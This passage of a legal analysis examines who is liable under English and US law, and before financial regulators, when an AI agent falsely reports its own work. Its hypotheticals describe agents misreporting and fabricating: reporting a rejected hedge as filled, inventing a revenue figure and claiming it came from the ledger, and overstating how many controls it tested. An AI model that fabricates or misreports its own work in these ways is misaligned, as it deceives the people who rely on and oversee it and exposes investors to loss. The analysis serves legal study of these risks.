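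The taskforce concluded that existing contract and negligence law can resolve most disputes. In its view, AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI's wrongs the way an employer is for an employee's. A company can still be liable for its own carelessness in building or using the system.

For false statements, the main issue is whether a court can attribute the AI's output to a person or company. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, an organization may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or expressly or implicitly represents that the output is accurate. An operator that sells an agent to place trades and report on them does much the same. Shoosmiths advises organizations to warn users that output may be wrong. Such a warning would weaken the fund's claim, just as Heller's disclaimer defeated Hedley Byrne's. But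 an English court could test the disclaimer for reasonableness under the 1977 Act.

The statement is less clear about developers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* emphasizes the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable as their systems become more autonomous. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* stresses that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. The two points are compatible, since false reports by agents are now foreseeable. But foreseeability alone is not enough under the English rule on financial loss, so the fund would still need to show that the developer took responsibility toward it.

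The taskforce found that updating an application could support a duty of care owed by its developer, a finding that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* singles out as surprising. In the hedge case, that developer would normally be the operator, which maintains the agent, and not the company that trained the model.

The taskforce also considered harm with several causes. Normally a claimant must show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. English courts sometimes accept proof that the breach materially contributed to the damage instead, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from this approach. This could matter if the operator's software garbled the bank's message and the model then guessed that the trade had succeeded, but only if both companies owed the fund a duty.

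Carelessness by the fund would reduce its damages. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous and avoidable. The fund manager did not know the hedge was missing, so its fault was less serious than the driver's. But Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that a commercial user is more likely than a private one to be found careless.

British product liability law would not help the fund either, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only injury and damage to private property. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce does count product liability among the established legal concepts that can give victims of AI harm a remedy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act, but reform would help the fund only if Parliament extended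 the Act to companies and financial losses. The commission's 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, also raised the possibility that nobody would be liable for some harm caused by autonomous systems, and asked whether AI might one day need some form of legal personality, without recommending it.

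## Who answers to investors when the false account reaches them?

Investors who relied on the letter listing the missing hedge could sue the fund manager for securities fraud, but the manager's honest belief that the letter was accurate is a strong defense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a better case because it can also penalize carelessness. Investors are best protected when a company puts a false figure in the documents for a public share offering, because they don't have to prove the company was at fault.

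### What an investor has to prove

Most private suits over false statements to investors rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule, reproduced in a primer by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court listed what a private claimant must prove:

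- a material misstatement or omission
- scienter
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the misstatement
- a financial loss
- a causal link between the misstatement and the loss

The letter was false, and a $50 million hedge would matter to any reasonable investor in the fund. But only people who bought or sold a security can sue, as the Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). An investor who put $1 million into the fund because of the letter qualifies. If the fund's only assets are the foreign ones, that investor loses about $40,000 from the 4 percent fall. An existing investor who was about to withdraw but stayed because of the letter loses the same amount per dollar invested but has no claim under the rule.

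In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on misstatements, covers half-truths but not pure silence. A letter saying only that the fund had ordered a hedge would be literally true, but it would be a half-truth if the bank had rejected the order. A letter that never mentioned currency risk would not violate that part of the rule.

### Scienter when no human knew

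The defendant in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) was an auditing firm that had also failed to notice someone else's lie. Leston Nay, president of a Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to invest in escrow accounts that did not exist and forbade his staff to open his mail. The customers sued the firm, which audited the brokerage, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court held that claimants had to prove scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud," and not just carelessness.

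California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* raises the question of whether an AI that drafts a false disclosure could have scienter. A court would almost certainly look to people instead. Since the fund manager did not intend to deceive, investors would have to argue that the manager was reckless. The Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept it in some form.

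Investors must also meet this standard early. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to state facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The manager has a very good innocent explanation, since its agent reported in writing that the hedge was in place.

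The same statute usually prevents investors from demanding documents until a judge lets the case proceed. The agent's logs might show that the manager had seen earlier false reports, but investors need that evidence before they can obtain the logs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025) thought claimants in one suit had plausibly identified one false or misleading statement, but it upheld the dismissal because they had not shown a strong inference of scienter.

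The SEC can demand documents before it sues, and two rulings from August 2026 illustrate how its position differs from that of private investors. Investors in Elanco, an animal health company, alleged that it had credited its growth to customer demand while concealing that it was overloading distributors with stock. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal of their suit because they had not adequately alleged scienter. The SEC sued Brian Hutchison, former chief executive of RTI Surgical, which had shipped orders early to meet revenue targets. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC won most of its claims without a trial because undisputed evidence established that he knew about the practice.

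### Whose state of mind is the company's?

Suppose a listed manufacturer uses a finance agent to compile its quarterly revenue. The agent cannot open the file from a Polish subsidiary, so it invents a figure of 12 million dollars and reports that it came from the ledger. The true figure is 3 million. The finance chief includes the 12 million in the company's published results. When the company corrects the results, its shares fall from 20 dollars to 16.

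A company has no mind, so courts have to decide whose state of mind counts. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Corporate State of Mind in Securities Cases* (2014) describes two older approaches. Under one, the company has the scienter of the employees who acted for it. Under the other, called collective knowledge, a court combines what different employees knew.

The Fifth Circuit took a narrow version of the first approach in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004). It considers only the state of mind of people who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. The Sixth Circuit had been closer to collective knowledge, but in *Omnicare* (2014) it adopted what it called a "middle ground". According to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation*, the judges worried that a company could otherwise be liable because a low-level employee, perhaps in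 another country, knew a statement was wrong. Under *Omnicare*, courts consider the state of mind of the speaker, people who helped prepare or approve the statement, and senior managers or directors who recklessly ignored or tolerated it afterward.

In the Second Circuit, investors must link the guilty individual to the statement, though they do not always have to identify that person. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors alleged that three employees knew of problems with a surgical gown that the company had publicly praised. The court would not attribute their knowledge to the company because the complaint did not say what part they had played in "crafting or reviewing the challenged statements" (quoted in Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Knowledge of Employees Who Played No Role* (2020)).

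Under any of these tests, the manufacturer lacks scienter if every person involved believed the 12 million dollar figure. Even collective knowledge would not help investors much, because there is no human knowledge to combine. A court would have to impute what the agent "knew" to the manufacturer, and that would not by itself establish an intent to deceive.

*Doshi v. General Cable* (2016) is the closest human parallel. The head of a division knew of theft and accounting errors in Brazil but did not report them to the parent company for months, and the parent published wrong figures. According to Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit A Corporate Executive's State of Mind May Only Be Imputed* (2016), the court held that even if he had been reckless in sending his division's data to the parent, only his knowledge could be attributed to the company, "not his state of mind". If a human's reckless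 internal report would not give the company scienter, a program's false report is unlikely to do so.

Under the Fifth Circuit's test, a company could reduce its exposure to fraud claims by replacing analysts with software. A human analyst who invented the 12 million dollars would have supplied information for the statement with a guilty mind, and investors could try to attribute that state of mind to the company. If an agent invents the same figure, there is no guilty mind to attribute. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are meant to prevent companies from reducing their liability this way.

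Courts occasionally infer corporate scienter from the size of the falsehood. When *Tellabs* returned to the Seventh Circuit in 2008, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, and reasoned that someone who approved the announcement must have known it was false. Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Significantly Increases the Burden of Pleading Corporate Scienter* notes that the Second Circuit treats such cases as "exceedingly rare", and the gown case was not one of them. The inference is also weaker when an agent compiles the figures, because a wildly wrong number could reach the public without anyone reading it. But investors could then argue that publishing it unread was reckless.

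Other countries have written some of these answers into statute. In the UK, a listed company is liable to investors for a false published statement only if someone with managerial responsibility, normally a director, knew it was false or was reckless. Japan is stricter: a company that files a false report is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent. In Germany, a company that publishes false inside information is liable unless it proves that it neither knew of the error nor was grossly negligent.

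### When does relying on the agent become reckless?

In securities fraud cases, American courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the defendant knew of the danger of misleading investors or the danger was too obvious to miss. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), the Second Circuit added that a defendant may be reckless if it failed to check information it had a duty to monitor, or ignored obvious signs of fraud.

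A manager who relies on a treasury agent that has never misreported is probably careless at most. If the manager had caught the agent reporting two rejected orders as filled the month before, and then wrote to investors without checking a third order it reported as filled, the manager could fairly be called reckless. A clause in the operator's contract requiring customers to verify factual claims could also count against the manager as evidence of knowing the risk, although ignoring standard terms is common and does not prove recklessness on its own.

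Known error rates matter more when an agent produces many figures. Suppose 40 figures in each of the manufacturer's quarterly reports come from the agent, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being invented. The chance of at least one invented figure in a report is $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent. Officers who know this and publish without checks accept a one in three chance of misinforming the market, and a court could well call that reckless. If the error rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be 0.4 percent, and publishing without checks would be much easier to defend.

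Companies may also tell investors that they monitor their agents, and that statement is not false merely because one bad report gets through. According to Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ*, the Third Circuit ruled in late 2025 that a company's failure to detect fraud did not make its disclosures about due diligence and monitoring actionable. A disclosure that described checks nobody carried out would be different.

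### Strict liability in a public offering

Before selling securities to the public, a company files a disclosure document called a registration statement. If that document contains a materially false statement, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to people who bought in the offering. The Supreme Court has called this liability "virtually absolute", and it applies even if nobody could have discovered the error.

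If the manufacturer repeated the revenue its agent had invented in a registration statement and sold shares at 20 dollars, an investor who bought 10,000 shares and still held them when the price had fallen to 16 dollars could claim up to 40,000 dollars. The manufacturer could reduce that amount only by proving that something else caused part of the fall. It could not defend itself by showing that its agent had deceived everyone.

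Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed are also liable, but unlike the company, they have a due diligence defense. They must prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge rejected this defense from several of the company's directors. He said that one of them, the company's outside lawyer, did not have to carry out an audit but should have checked matters that were easy to verify. A finance chief who never compared the agent's figure of 12 million dollars with the subsidiary's file would lose under that standard.

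The defense is easier for the parts of a registration statement that an expert, such as an auditor, has certified. Other defendants need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt those parts. An AI agent's report would not count as certified by an expert, because the expert must be a person who has agreed in writing to be named.

Section 11 does not help the fund's investors, since private funds normally sell without a registration statement. Public investors can use it only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement they say was false, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing can be impossible if other shares were trading at the same time. The law firm Skadden (2026) expected tracing to become a focus of litigation in 2026.

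Statements of opinion get more protection. The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, on section 11, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it is wrong. It can still mislead by omission. For example, "We believe our currency risk is hedged" implies a reasonable basis for the belief, and an unchecked message from an AI agent may not be one.

### Carelessness under the Advisers Act

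The SEC could use a different law against the fund manager. Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on an adviser's clients. In *SEC v. Capital Gains* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC does not have to prove intent, and courts have since treated negligence as enough.

However, a federal appeals court held in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006) that a private fund manager's client is the fund, not its investors. The SEC responded with Rule 206(4)-8, which prohibits false statements to a fund's investors, including negligent ones. The manager's letter fits that rule well. The SEC might also use section 206(2), because the manager owed the fund a duty of care.

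Investors cannot use these provisions to recover their losses. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that section 206 gives private parties no right to damages, although a client may be able to cancel its advisory contract and recover fees. The SEC can pass money it collects on to harmed investors. It reports that it returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 of them in the fiscal year that ended in September (SEC, 2026).

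The SEC may not pursue many honest mistakes, however. It brought 348 enforcement actions that year, down from 456 the year before and 583 in 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks* (Magee and Kernisky, 2026) describes the new director, David Woodcock, as focused on fraud and somewhat tolerant of honest mistakes. A manager who corrected the letter as soon as it learned the truth would be a less likely target than one who kept quiet.

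### Two firms whose models went wrong

AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm in California, kept quiet about an error in the computer model it used to choose shares. The model worked largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers made the error in April 2007 when they connected a new risk component to the rest of the model. Some parts sent numbers as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them properly. The model therefore gave too little weight to risks such as heavy exposure to one industry.

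An employee discovered the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told the staff not to disclose or fix it. Clients were already complaining about poor results and too much exposure to certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. When a director asked about the model in October, the senior official said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm told the SEC only after the agency announced an examination, and it told clients in April 2010. The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about 217 million dollars.

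The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC charged its holding company under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which cover false statements and deceptive practices in selling securities and require only negligence. It charged the two advisory companies in the group under section 206(2). The official, co-founder Barr Rosenberg, had created the model. The SEC (2011) charged him under section 206(1) as well, which requires scienter, and he accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the industry. None of them admitted the findings. Investors separately obtained a $65 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

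These were the SEC's first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC (2012). They mostly concerned what people did after June 2009, when they knew about the error. But the agency also criticized the firm's controls from 2007 on, including the lack of an independent check on the programmers' code. A manager deceived by its AI agent is in roughly the same position as the firm before June 2009, with weak controls but no knowledge that anything was wrong.

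The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu deceived his employer, the investment firm Two Sigma, where he built models that predicted share prices. Between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu allegedly altered at least 14 models so that they largely copied the forecasts of existing ones, while telling the firm that their forecasts were original. He earned millions of dollars in extra pay. The changes caused at least $165 million of harm to some clients, which Two Sigma repaid.

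The SEC charged Wu in September 2025 under section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day, and Wu was a fugitive at the time, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

Although Wu had deceived Two Sigma, the firm agreed in January 2025 to pay 90 million dollars in penalties to settle SEC charges that it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its models. Employees had warned as early as 2019 that staff could change the models without adequate controls. A firm deceived from inside may therefore still be at fault if it ignored the weakness that made the deception possible. The same may be true of a manager that knows its treasury agent sometimes reports rejected trades as filled and does nothing about it.

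In both cases, people hid what was wrong with the software. The reported cases from 2025 and 2026 concern what people say about AI, and none appears to involve a figure that an AI invented and a company then gave to investors as true. Securities class actions rose 30 percent in the first half of 2026, and AI suits were the dominant group (Randall, 2026, *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*). CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) attributes such suits mainly to gaps between companies' claims about AI and their actual performance or technology. In October the SEC sued the alleged operators of a fake crypto platform over nonexistent AI trading signals (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*), which people, not an AI, had invented.

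### The company's books and the officers' certificate

Companies with SEC-registered securities must also keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls under section 13(b)(2) of the Exchange Act. The books and controls must provide the level of detail and assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs." The SEC can enforce both duties without proving intent, but investors cannot sue under them.

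The manufacturer's books became false when the agent recorded the $12 million entry, before anyone published it. Its controls may still have been reasonable if a second system normally compared each figure with its source and failed this once, but they were probably inadequate if the only check was asking the agent whether it had used the ledger.

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by people with a major role in those controls.

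An officer who believed an agent's invented revenue can still truthfully certify the figures "based on my knowledge", but the statement about controls is harder to defend. Suppose an agent reports that it tested 200 accounting controls and all passed, when it tested only 60. The officers then certify an evaluation that mostly did not happen. They may have been honest, but they are responsible for having a process that would reveal the missing tests.

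Section 906 makes an officer criminally liable only for certifying a report while knowing that it does not comply with the law, so an officer deceived by an agent should be safe from that charge. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million for willful violations. Investors sometimes cite a false certificate as evidence of scienter in a Rule 10b-5 suit, but courts generally also want evidence that the officer ignored warning signs.

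Officers can lose pay even if they did not know the accounts were false. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recover a year's bonuses and profits on share sales from its chief executive and finance chief. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that this applies even if the misconduct was not theirs. It is unclear whether an agent's invention would count as misconduct if no person did anything wrong. Stock exchange rules from 2023 avoid this question by requiring companies to recover excess incentive pay after a restatement, regardless of who was at fault. If the finance chief received a 300,000 dollar bonus based on revenue the agent invented, and would have earned 200,000 on the real figure, the company must generally recover the extra 100,000.

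### Can investors reach the operator or the developer?

Investors may prefer to sue the operator or the developer, especially if the manager has little money. But under Rule 10b-5(b), only the person who "makes" a false statement is liable for it. In *Janus v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), an investment adviser had allegedly helped write false prospectuses for the Janus mutual funds. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over what a statement contains and whether to communicate it. The adviser, which Justice Clarence Thomas compared to a speechwriter, was not the maker because the funds were legally separate and had issued the prospectuses.

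The manager signed the investor letter and decided to send it, so the manager made the statement. The operator supplied a false fact for the letter but had less to do with it than the adviser had with the prospectuses, and the developer had even less. Even if the agent had drafted and emailed the letter, the manager would probably still have made the statement, because the manager had authority over what the agent sent in its name.

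Investors cannot avoid *Janus* by alleging that the operator helped the manager. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate* (1994) that private claimants cannot sue anyone for aiding and abetting a violation of section 10(b). The defendant in that case was a bank overseeing a bond issue, which had delayed an independent review of a doubtful land valuation before the issuer defaulted. In *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), the Court rejected a claim against suppliers that had taken part in sham deals to inflate a cable company's revenue, because investors had not relied on anything the suppliers did. An operator that only made a mistake has a stronger defense than those suppliers.

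*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) allows a narrower claim against people who knowingly spread false statements they did not make. Francis Lorenzo, a banker, emailed investors false statements that his boss had written. He was not their maker under *Janus*, but the Court held that he could be liable for a fraudulent scheme. *Circuit Split Reflects Disagreement* (Atkinson and Yuan, 2023) explains that appeals courts have since disagreed about how this scheme liability relates to claims over misstatements. An operator might come within *Lorenzo* if its staff knew that the agent was sending investors false positions and let it continue, but it would not if the agent had only misinformed the manager and nobody at the operator knew.

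The SEC can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to another person's violation. If the manager lacked scienter, it did not violate Rule 10b-5, so the SEC could not charge the operator with aiding a violation of that rule. The SEC would have to rely on a rule the manager broke through negligence, such as Rule 206(4)-8, and still prove that people at the operator were at least reckless. The hidden instruction to describe every submitted order as "in place" would be good evidence of recklessness, but an isolated error by the model would not.

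A regulated operator is easier to hold liable. AXA Rosenberg's model came from a separate research company in the same group, and the SEC could charge that company directly under section 206(2) because it was an investment adviser. An operator whose agent chooses shares for clients may also be an investment adviser. The treasury agent's operator probably is not, because an ordinary currency forward is not normally a security.

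## What do financial regulators require of firms that run autonomous agents?

When a financial firm's AI agent gives a false account, regulators look first to the firm, even if another company built the agent. They mostly rely on older rules, which require a firm to supervise its business and keep records but do not entitle a deceived deployer to compensation from the operator or the developer. Much of what regulators have published on agents is non-binding suggestions, speeches and drafts.

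### What FINRA suggests

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC, regulates American brokers. It has been more specific about agents than the SEC has. FINRA does not oversee the fund manager in the hedge case, because the manager is an investment adviser, but its rules would apply if a brokerage used the same treasury agent to hedge its own foreign assets.

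FINRA (2025) added a chapter on generative AI to its 2026 oversight report. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), it was the first of these reports to discuss the risks of agents. In the chapter, *GenAI*, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user meant to give them. Long chains of reasoning can also make an outcome hard to trace, and a badly designed reward, such as ratings that favor reports of success, could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

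The chapter does not list false reports about an agent's own work as a separate risk. The closest risk it lists is hallucination, which FINRA defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. An agent's false report that a hedge is in place fits that definition, but the chapter's examples are misread rules and wrong client or market data.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it also mentions storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and checking regularly for errors.

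Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post FINRA published on January 27, 2026, draws on what FINRA staff learned from talking to firms. It describes six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including one that executes trades and another that monitors trading for signs of manipulation. According to its disclaimer, the post creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones.

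FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7. A quarter of its member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA's suggested practices include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

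A brokerage that followed the last suggestion could not use the treasury agent in its present form. The agent could draft the order, but an employee would have to submit it and would probably see the bank's rejection. The brokerage would save less time than it hoped, but it would no longer rely solely on the agent to report the bank's response.

Lawyers and journalists treat these suggestions as more than optional. DLA Piper (2025) interprets the 2026 report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing as evidence that a firm has designed its procedures reasonably. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes logging and limits on an agent's authority as emerging baseline expectations, although no formal rule changes have appeared. This view seems right in practice, because an examiner will probably ask a firm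 why it ignored published advice. But to discipline the firm, FINRA would still have to prove that the firm broke a rule.

### The rules that bind brokers

The main binding rule, FINRA Rule 3110, requires each brokerage to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm keeps final responsibility. It must have written procedures, and a licensed supervisor must review its securities transactions and record the review.

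Rule 3110 covers the activities of "associated persons", whom FINRA's by-laws define mainly as human beings. An AI agent is not one of them, so the firm has to supervise the employees who set up, use and check the agent. FINRA already takes a similar approach to trading algorithms. Since 2017, people at a brokerage who are primarily responsible for designing an algorithmic share-trading strategy have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders.

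The "reasonably designed" standard does not require firms to guarantee accuracy, so a brokerage does not automatically breach the rule when its agent misreports one order. It probably does breach the rule if nobody was responsible for comparing the agent's reports with the banks' replies.

The SEC fined the brokerage Knight Capital 12 million dollars over a 2012 trading failure that one of the firm's own systems had warned about. It imposed the fine under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their own access to markets. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers. Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight's trading system then sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes.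 The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure for a second person to check the technician's work.

Brokers must also keep records. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of each order for securities, "whether executed or unexecuted", so brokers must record rejected orders too. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. A broker that stores records electronically must use a format that nobody can alter, or keep an audit trail of every change. The audit trail would show whether an agent had recorded a rejection and then overwritten it with "filled".

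Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's supervision and recordkeeping duties change materially once an AI system can act. The rules have not changed, but an agent that submits orders and receives replies creates many more events that a firm may have to record.

### What SEC officials have said

The SEC oversees the fund manager if the manager has registered with it, as most large advisers have. SEC Chairman Atkins told a technology conference in 2026 that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He also said that firms must tell investors how they use those tools, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they choose.

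The law the SEC enforces is narrower than responsibility for outcomes, which taken literally would make the manager answerable for every false report, however good its checks. Even the Advisers Act provisions that do not require intent generally require carelessness. Atkins also said he was speaking for himself, so his remark neither binds the SEC nor gives a manager a defense.

Atkins praised how the SEC handled electronic trading in the 1990s, when its staff gave case-by-case relief for several years before the agency wrote rules. If the SEC does the same for agents, managers could wait a long time for a rule.

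In *Remarks To The American Bar Association*, Brian Daly (2025), who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, imagined an adviser pairing hundreds of pages of fund documents with its own AI agent so that investors could interact with the material. He asked whether the adviser, the developer or a third-party platform would be liable if the agent gave bad advice. He left the question open and invited the industry to discuss it. His example concerns an agent that misinforms a firm's customers, but the same question arises with the missing hedge, where an agent misinforms the firm.

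In January Daly said that advisers could use AI to help vote their clients' shares. But he thought models that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). An agent that chooses and places a hedge would raise the same concern.

Daly discussed liability again on February 3, in a presentation to the mutual fund industry's trade association. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that he thought liability concerns were slowing adoption but "should not be insurmountable." He invited firms to propose pilot programs or request no-action relief, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). In a no-action letter, SEC staff state that they would not recommend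 enforcement over a practice the firm has described to them. Such a letter might reassure a fund manager about SEC enforcement, but it would not stop the fund's investors from suing.

By October Daly was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). His speeches, like Atkins's remarks, do not bind the SEC. A manager who follows his advice must work out how the existing rules apply to an agent.

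The most important of those rules is Rule 206(4)-7 under the Advisers Act. A registered adviser must adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. A policy for the treasury agent might require someone to obtain the bank's confirmation before the firm tells investors about a hedge. A manager with one employee who forgot such a policy would be in a much better position than a manager that had never considered the risk.

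In 2022, the SEC proposed requiring investment advisers to investigate outside companies before giving them important functions and to monitor them afterward. The rule would probably have covered an operator that hedged a fund's currency risk, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. An adviser's general duty of care still applies when it hires a supplier, but no SEC rule sets out the steps it must take.

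The SEC (2026) nevertheless lists advisers' compliance programs and emerging technologies, including "super intelligence", in its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are asking advisers how they train and supervise staff on AI. A manager would struggle to give a good answer if nobody on its staff knew that the treasury agent could report a rejected order as filled.

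### The CFTC and the Treasury-backed framework

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and swaps, and whether its rules apply to the hedge depends on how the contract settles. If the bank would have delivered the currency at the end, the contract is an ordinary forward, which is exempt from most of the CFTC's swap rules. If the two sides would only have settled the difference in dollars, as is common for currencies with exchange controls, it is a swap.

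In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding regulated firms that their existing duties apply whether they build their own AI or obtain it from a supplier. The advisory created no new duties and covered AI in general, with no separate rules for agents.

The CFTC's binding rule on supervision, Rule 166.3, requires registered firms to diligently supervise the work of their "partners, officers, employees and agents". That wording is broader than FINRA's, but a court would probably read "agents" to mean people and companies, because software cannot be an agent in law. The firm must still supervise the people who rely on the software.

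The CFTC applied this rule in May 2024 when it fined J.P. Morgan Securities $200 million, offsetting half against penalties from bank regulators. The firm's surveillance system had missed billions of order messages on one exchange between 2014 and 2021. The firm had assumed that data coming straight from the exchange was complete and had not tested this. AI agents are a less reliable source than an exchange's own data feed, so if that assumption was no excuse, a firm will struggle to defend an untested assumption that its agent's reports are true.

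A partnership backed by the US Treasury published a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a glossary of AI terms in early 2026. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* summarizes both alongside FINRA's report. The framework adapts NIST's general guidance on AI risk for financial firms. Using it is voluntary, but an examiner can easily question a firm that adopts its controls and then fails to carry them out.

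### Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and the EU

Foreign authorities also hold the regulated firm responsible. They differ more on whether a named individual is accountable and whether the regulator has authority over the supplier. The table covers Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

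| Authority | Who is answerable? | Is a named senior manager accountable? | Does a regulator supervise suppliers directly? | Is the guidance final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | The firm | Yes, the one responsible for that area | Only those the UK Treasury designates as critical | Existing rules apply; no separate AI rulebook |
| MAS | The firm, with oversight by its board and senior management | Yes, under separate guidelines from 2020 | Generally no | Draft published in November 2025 |
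| HKMA | The bank's board and senior management | No specific post for AI | Generally no | Yes: principles from 2019, circular from 2024 |
| ESMA | The firm's management body | No, the body is responsible as a whole | Only those EU authorities designate as critical | Yes: statement from May 2024, not binding |

Britain's system puts the most pressure on individuals. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. No senior manager role is specific to AI, so responsibility for a treasury agent would depend on who runs the treasury or the firm's technology.

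In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, 81,620 pounds for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier adequately. TSB had moved its customers' data to a new system in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterward. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, which turned out to be wrong. A senior manager who accepted an agent's unchecked report on a 50 million dollar hedge could face a similar complaint, though one missed confirmation is a much smaller failure than botching the move of a whole bank's customer data.

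In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish clearer, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI.

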